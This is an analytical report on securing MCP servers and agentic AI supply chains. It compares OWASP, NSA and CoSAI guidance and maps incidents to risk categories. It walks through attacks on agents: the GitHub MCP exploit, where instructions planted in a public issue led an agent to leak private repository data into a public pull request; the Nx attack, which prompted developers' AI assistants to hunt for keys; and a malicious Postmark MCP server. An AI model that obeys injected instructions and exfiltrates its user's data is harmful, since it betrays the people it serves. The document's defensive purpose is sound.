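The NSA agrees with OWASP that a server should check every tool call against a defined schema. OWASP calls for signatures on tools, dependencies and manifests, and the NSA also recommends signing sensitive messages individually and giving messages an expiry time. Encryption protects a message only between two endpoints, and a gateway along the way may decrypt it. A signature stays with the message, and an expiry time limits how long someone could reuse a captured message, such as a payment request. Neither helps if the server that signs the message is malicious.

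CoSAI released its paper three weeks before OWASP released its guide. Both organizations say that servers must not pass tokens through and should exchange them under RFC 8693. OWASP's minimum includes a hardened container, but CoSAI warns against relying on containers as a strong security boundary and suggests additional sandboxes such as gVisor or Kata Containers.

CoSAI also recommends trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that shield a running program even from the machine's administrator. The hardware can use remote attestation to prove to a client which code it has loaded, and the client can refuse to connect if that code does not match the expected version. This could expose a rug pull in a remote server's code, but it does not fix flaws in the approved code. One of the four leads of the CoSAI group works for Intel, which sells this kind of hardware. For a small team,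 an extra sandbox is probably more practical.

Bastion also criticises OWASP for neglecting third-party servers, but the November 2025 guide largely covers them. Bastion's complaints about missing threat models and incident-response plans are stronger. CoSAI's paper partly makes up for the missing threat models by listing nearly forty threats in twelve categories.

### Checking tool calls as they happen

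Most of the developer guide's controls sit inside the server, where a customer can't confirm that they work. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* identifies a related gap in the protocol, which has no built-in step for checking a call against a policy before the call runs.

The Agent Control Standard addresses this from the agent's side. OWASP (2026) announced on 2 September that the standard had been donated to the GenAI Security Project. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a common way for agent platforms to provide hooks, which are points where the platform pauses and consults another program. Fogel (2026) writes in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* that this program can permit, deny or modify an action, ask about it or defer it. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor to the standard and sells such controls.

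OWASP's *Supported hooks*, part of a similar specification called AOS, describes an agent that reads an email about a suspicious login and decides to text its user. Before the text goes out, the platform sends the checking program the phone number, the message and the model's stated reason. Other hooks cover a tool's result before the agent processes it and new information before the agent stores it, the latter being a specific place to stop memory poisoning.

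Because these checks run on the customer's side, they can also cover third-party servers. An organisation still has to write the rules, such as a ban on replies that contain another customer's ticket number. The project's README, *Agent Control Standard*, describes version 0.1 of the standard as a public preview and leaves support for denying and modifying calls within MCP itself to version 3. Until then, enforcement depends on the hooks each agent platform already has.

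In November 2026 OWASP also listed *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a newer resource on agentic applications as a whole.

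## Third-party tools in OWASP's supply-chain risk entries

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, between the releases of the two MCP guides. The fourth entry, ASI04 ("Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities"), covers agents, tools and related material that come from third parties and may be "malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit", as quoted in Velida's *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*.

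MCP servers are only one kind of component under ASI04. *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, a lesson from the security vendor Snyk, also lists models, datasets, prompt templates, plug-ins, other agents, registries and the channels that deliver updates. Almost every agent depends on some of these. In the newsletter *Angles of Attack*, disesdi argues that ASI04 is hard to call a single threat.

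OWASP's *ASI04*, an early public draft, lists four typical forms of supply-chain risk: a poisoned prompt template that an agent loads from elsewhere, hidden instructions in a tool's description, a look-alike tool or service, and a package that uses a developer's own AI assistant against them. The draft's example of the last is the Nx attack, in which attackers published a tampered version of the Nx build tool. It searched developers' machines for AI assistants and prompted those assistants to find valuable keys. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

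### Tools that arrive while the agent runs

In conventional supply-chain security, a developer chooses packages, the build system lists their versions, and a scanner checks them before release. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) describes these dependencies as a finite set that a team can count and verify in advance.

An agent keeps adding components to its supply chain after release. When a task begins, its host may fetch tool descriptions from a server, load a prompt from a remote store, or search a registry for a tool that nobody chose beforehand. A scan of the released software doesn't cover these additions, so an attacker can use them to compromise the agent without changing its source code, its model's weights or the machines it runs on.

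Shared registries can spread the damage. In a hypothetical example from Snyk, a finance agent connects to a fake email tool, and the company's registry stores the tool as approved. Two other agents, each with access to different data, then get it from the registry.

How far this applies depends on the agent. Velida's health-data assistant, Biotrackr, has twelve tools compiled into the program, so changing them requires a new release. But it loads its system prompt, the model's standing instructions, from a cloud settings store. If someone edited the prompt there, the agent would use the new text after its next restart, and the code's history would not record the edit.

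### Where ASI04 overlaps with other entries

ASI02, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool harmfully. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker uses text to mislead the agent into treating current records as old and deleting them. The tool in this example works as its developer intended, whereas ASI04 covers tools that someone has poisoned or impersonated before the agent uses them.

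A real incident can fit both entries. In July 2025 Amazon disclosed that someone had inserted an instruction to wipe users' systems into its Amazon Q coding extension. Amazon unknowingly published the change, but the instruction did not work as intended. The ASI04 draft uses this as its first attack scenario, while OWASP's launch post for the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) lists it under ASI02. Both choices are defensible, because the instruction arrived through the supply chain and would have done its damage through legitimate tools.

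In *Package security problems for AI agents*, Nesbitt (2026) found scenarios involving software packages in all ten categories of the Top 10, so a team that reads only ASI04 will miss some of them.

OWASP's separate Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs) also has a supply-chain entry, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*. It deals mainly with what goes into such an application, including training data, pre-trained models and software packages. One of its scenarios is a fake copy, containing malware, of WizardLM, a model that was no longer available. Another is a malicious LoRA adapter, a small add-on that changes how a model behaves.

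Supply chain fell from third to fourth (LLM04) in the new edition of the LLM list, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a community vote determined three-quarters of each entry's score, and a collection of 7,714 incidents determined the rest. The lower rank therefore doesn't show that these attacks became rarer.

The new edition applies the LLM list when a model is a component of an application and the agentic list when the model acts through tools. The ASI04 draft makes a related distinction between static and runtime risks. Both distinctions have exceptions, because ASI04 also covers models and datasets, and some platforms can download a LoRA adapter and apply it to a model already in service. A company whose agent runs on a downloaded model needs both entries.

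### The mitigations and the two MCP guides

ASI04 has nine mitigations, and most have a counterpart in at least one of the MCP guides:

| ASI04 mitigation | Nearest control in the third-party guide | Nearest control in the developer guide |
|---|---|---|
| Sign prompts and tool definitions; keep an inventory of components | Secure server discovery | Signed tool manifests |
| Allow only approved, pinned packages; scan for look-alike names | Discovery and governance workflow | Pinned dependencies and tool approval |
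| Run sensitive agents in sandboxes; require reproducible builds | Client sandboxing | Hardened containers |
| Review changes to prompts and memory structures | Governance workflow, in part | Peer review |
| Authenticate other agents and sign messages between them | Authentication, in part | A separate identity for each agent |
| Recheck signatures and hashes at runtime; watch behaviour | Monitoring | Signature checks, logging and monitoring |
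| Pin prompts, tools and settings by hash; release changes in stages | Governance workflow, in part | Signed and pinned tools |
| Keep a kill switch for tools, prompts and connections | None in OWASP's summary | Advice on revocation |
| Assume that the model or a component will fail | Least privilege and human oversight | Isolation and short-lived tokens |

The inventory should include a software bill of materials, which lists every package in the product, and an equivalent list for AI components such as models and prompt templates. A reproducible build gives an identical program whenever anyone repeats it from the same source code, which makes tampering during the build detectable.

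ASI04 goes furthest beyond the MCP guides with its kill switch, which should disable a compromised tool across every deployment at once. Velida can cut off Biotrackr within minutes by revoking its key to the data services, but he has no switch for a single tool. He counts five of the nine mitigations as fully in place and the other four as partly so. Biotrackr has only one agent and no tools that load at runtime, so a company with many third-party servers should expect more work.

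### The Postmark package

Postmark is a service that sends email for other applications, and its owner, ActiveCampaign, maintains an official MCP server in a public GitHub repository. In September 2025 Koi, a security company, reported that a developer had copied this code and published it on npm under the same name, `postmark-mcp`. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that made the developer's address a hidden (BCC) recipient of every email. The agent had no sign of the extra recipient, because the line was in the server's code and the tool still returned a confirmation that the message had been sent.

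Koi called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use and estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the developer. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, each by a different organisation. The Hacker News' *First malicious MCP server found* (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Neither download count measures how many organisations sent email through the malicious version.

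Koi also describes the package as a tool that could earn users' trust over months. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's government cybersecurity team, dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, all the clean versions came out within about two days, so a long list of versions doesn't necessarily mean a long track record.

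A provenance check could have stopped the package before anyone installed it. Postmark said the package was not official, and a reviewer could have learned this by starting from Postmark's own repository. Confirming that the publisher was a real person would not have been enough, because Koi describes him as a software engineer who used his own name and had legitimate projects on GitHub. A scan for misspelled names could also have missed the package, since its name matched the official one exactly.

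On 17 September, pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept a company on clean code. A company that first installed version 1.0.16 would have locked in the malicious line by pinning it, so the code also had to be reviewed. Comparing the two versions would have shown a single added line with an unfamiliar email address. Hashes of the tool descriptions would not have detected the change, because only the code had changed.

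Limits on outbound network traffic would probably have failed, because the package could have Postmark deliver an extra copy of an email without contacting the attacker directly. Even a container that could connect only to Postmark would have let that request through.

Snyk recommends restricting unexpected email recipients as well as network destinations. In this case, the restriction would have had to apply between the MCP server and Postmark, because the server added the hidden recipient after the agent had called the tool. A person approving the call would have seen only the intended recipients, and a check on tool calls inside the agent platform would also have missed the hidden one.

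Monitoring could have caught the theft after the first copied email, since the sending log would have shown the same unknown recipient for every message. Koi reports that its own product flagged a change in the package's behaviour when version 1.0.16 appeared, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. On 26 September the public database OSV listed the package as malicious (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025), which gave other security tools a record to match against.

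The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but it stayed on users' machines, and companies had to find it themselves. A company with a kill switch could have revoked the key its server used with Postmark, which would have stopped the copying along with all other email from that server.

### The GitHub exploit

OWASP's launch post gives an exploit of GitHub's official MCP server as its example of ASI04. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the original demonstration, which used a test account with one public repository and several private ones:

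1. The researchers filed an issue in the public repository, as any GitHub user could. It contained instructions to collect information about the repository's owner from the owner's other repositories.
2. Acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the instructions and used the owner's access to open the private repositories.
4. It then put what it had found into a public pull request, a proposed change to the repository. The text included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

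Claude Desktop, the application in the test, prompts users to approve each tool call by default. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

The hostile text was in the issue, and Invariant Labs states that the flaw was not in the server's code. The ASI04 draft links to the same report but wrongly describes the attack as a malicious tool with instructions hidden in its metadata. In a version from Sotiropoulos's January 2026 slides, an attacker uses "malicious metadata or parameters" to make the tool return misleading suggestions. This is closer to the reported attack because the harmful text reaches the model in a tool's result. However, an outsider could file the issue without tampering with the tool.

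Vetting the server would not have helped, since even a signed, pinned copy would have returned the same issue. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison treats the case as prompt injection and attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. By the draft's distinction, ASI02 fits better than ASI04, since the agent misused a tool that nobody had compromised. ASI01, which covers attacks that redirect an agent's goals, also fits.

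Placing the exploit under ASI04 could lead a security team to spend its time inspecting servers when it should be limiting what its agents can access. There is an argument for keeping it there, because *SOK*, a paper on attacks against running agents, includes data in the supply chain, and an issue is data that the agent depends on for its answer. But that definition would also cover every email and web page an agent reads, and an organisation cannot vet or pin them all.

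Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs. Its own product can enforce a stricter rule of one repository per session. In the demonstration, this rule would have blocked the agent when it moved from the public repository to a private one. It would also block legitimate work across several repositories, such as updating a shared library and the programs that use it.

Since August 2025, GitHub's server has scanned tool calls involving public repositories for credentials such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This partial defence could stop an agent from publishing a password, but it would not detect a salary or someone's plans to move.

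### The MCP Top 10 and the case for finer categories

OWASP's MCP Top 10, a project led by Vandana Verma Sehgal, divides the subject more finely. OWASP's project page still described the list as a beta in late November 2026, with pilot testing under way and a final release to follow. The entries still have 2025 in their numbers. Three of them bear most directly on third-party tools:

- **MCP03, Tool Poisoning:** an attacker compromises a tool, a plug-in or its output to mislead the model. This is wider than the usual meaning.
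- **MCP04, Software Supply Chain Attacks and Dependency Tampering:** a compromised dependency changes an agent's behaviour or opens a backdoor.
- **MCP09, Shadow MCP Servers:** employees run servers that the organisation has not approved.

The Postmark package belongs under MCP04, and MCP09 describes why a company might have trouble finding its copies of the package. The GitHub exploit fits best under MCP06, which covers prompt injection through the material a model reads. MCP03 could also apply, because its definition includes tool outputs. Even so, for these two cases the MCP Top 10 gives a security team a clearer starting point than ASI04, since it separates malicious packages from malicious text. A company that builds its procedures around the list should allow for changes before the final release.

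*MCP-38* divides the threats further, into 38 categories. Its researchers started from the parts of the protocol an attacker could control, compared the possible failures with existing frameworks, and kept those they found evidence for in laboratory tests or real use. They argue that OWASP's LLM and agentic lists cover MCP only partly. Their main example is the rug pull, which falls under several agentic entries but matches none of them precisely.

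This criticism is fair about classification, but teams that follow ASI04 have some protection against rug pulls whether or not the list has a separate entry for the attack. ASI04 calls for pinning tools by hash and rolling back if the hash or the tool's behaviour changes.

*MCP-38* also leaves the MCP Top 10 out of its comparison of frameworks, so its claim that no existing framework has a vocabulary for MCP's particular threats is too strong. It reviews four frameworks: the two broader OWASP lists, the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques and a general AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The comparison also reflects the researchers' own judgement, and they count their 38 categories as full coverage without an independent test for gaps.

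*MCP-38* is most useful for grouping threats by the kind of defence they need. It puts impersonated servers, rug pulls and tampered dependencies in one group because signing and identity checks help against them. Another group contains attacks that chain harmless tools together to steal data, where the main defence is to isolate untrusted text in the host. The Postmark package falls into the first group and the GitHub exploit into the second, although OWASP has used both to illustrate ASI04.
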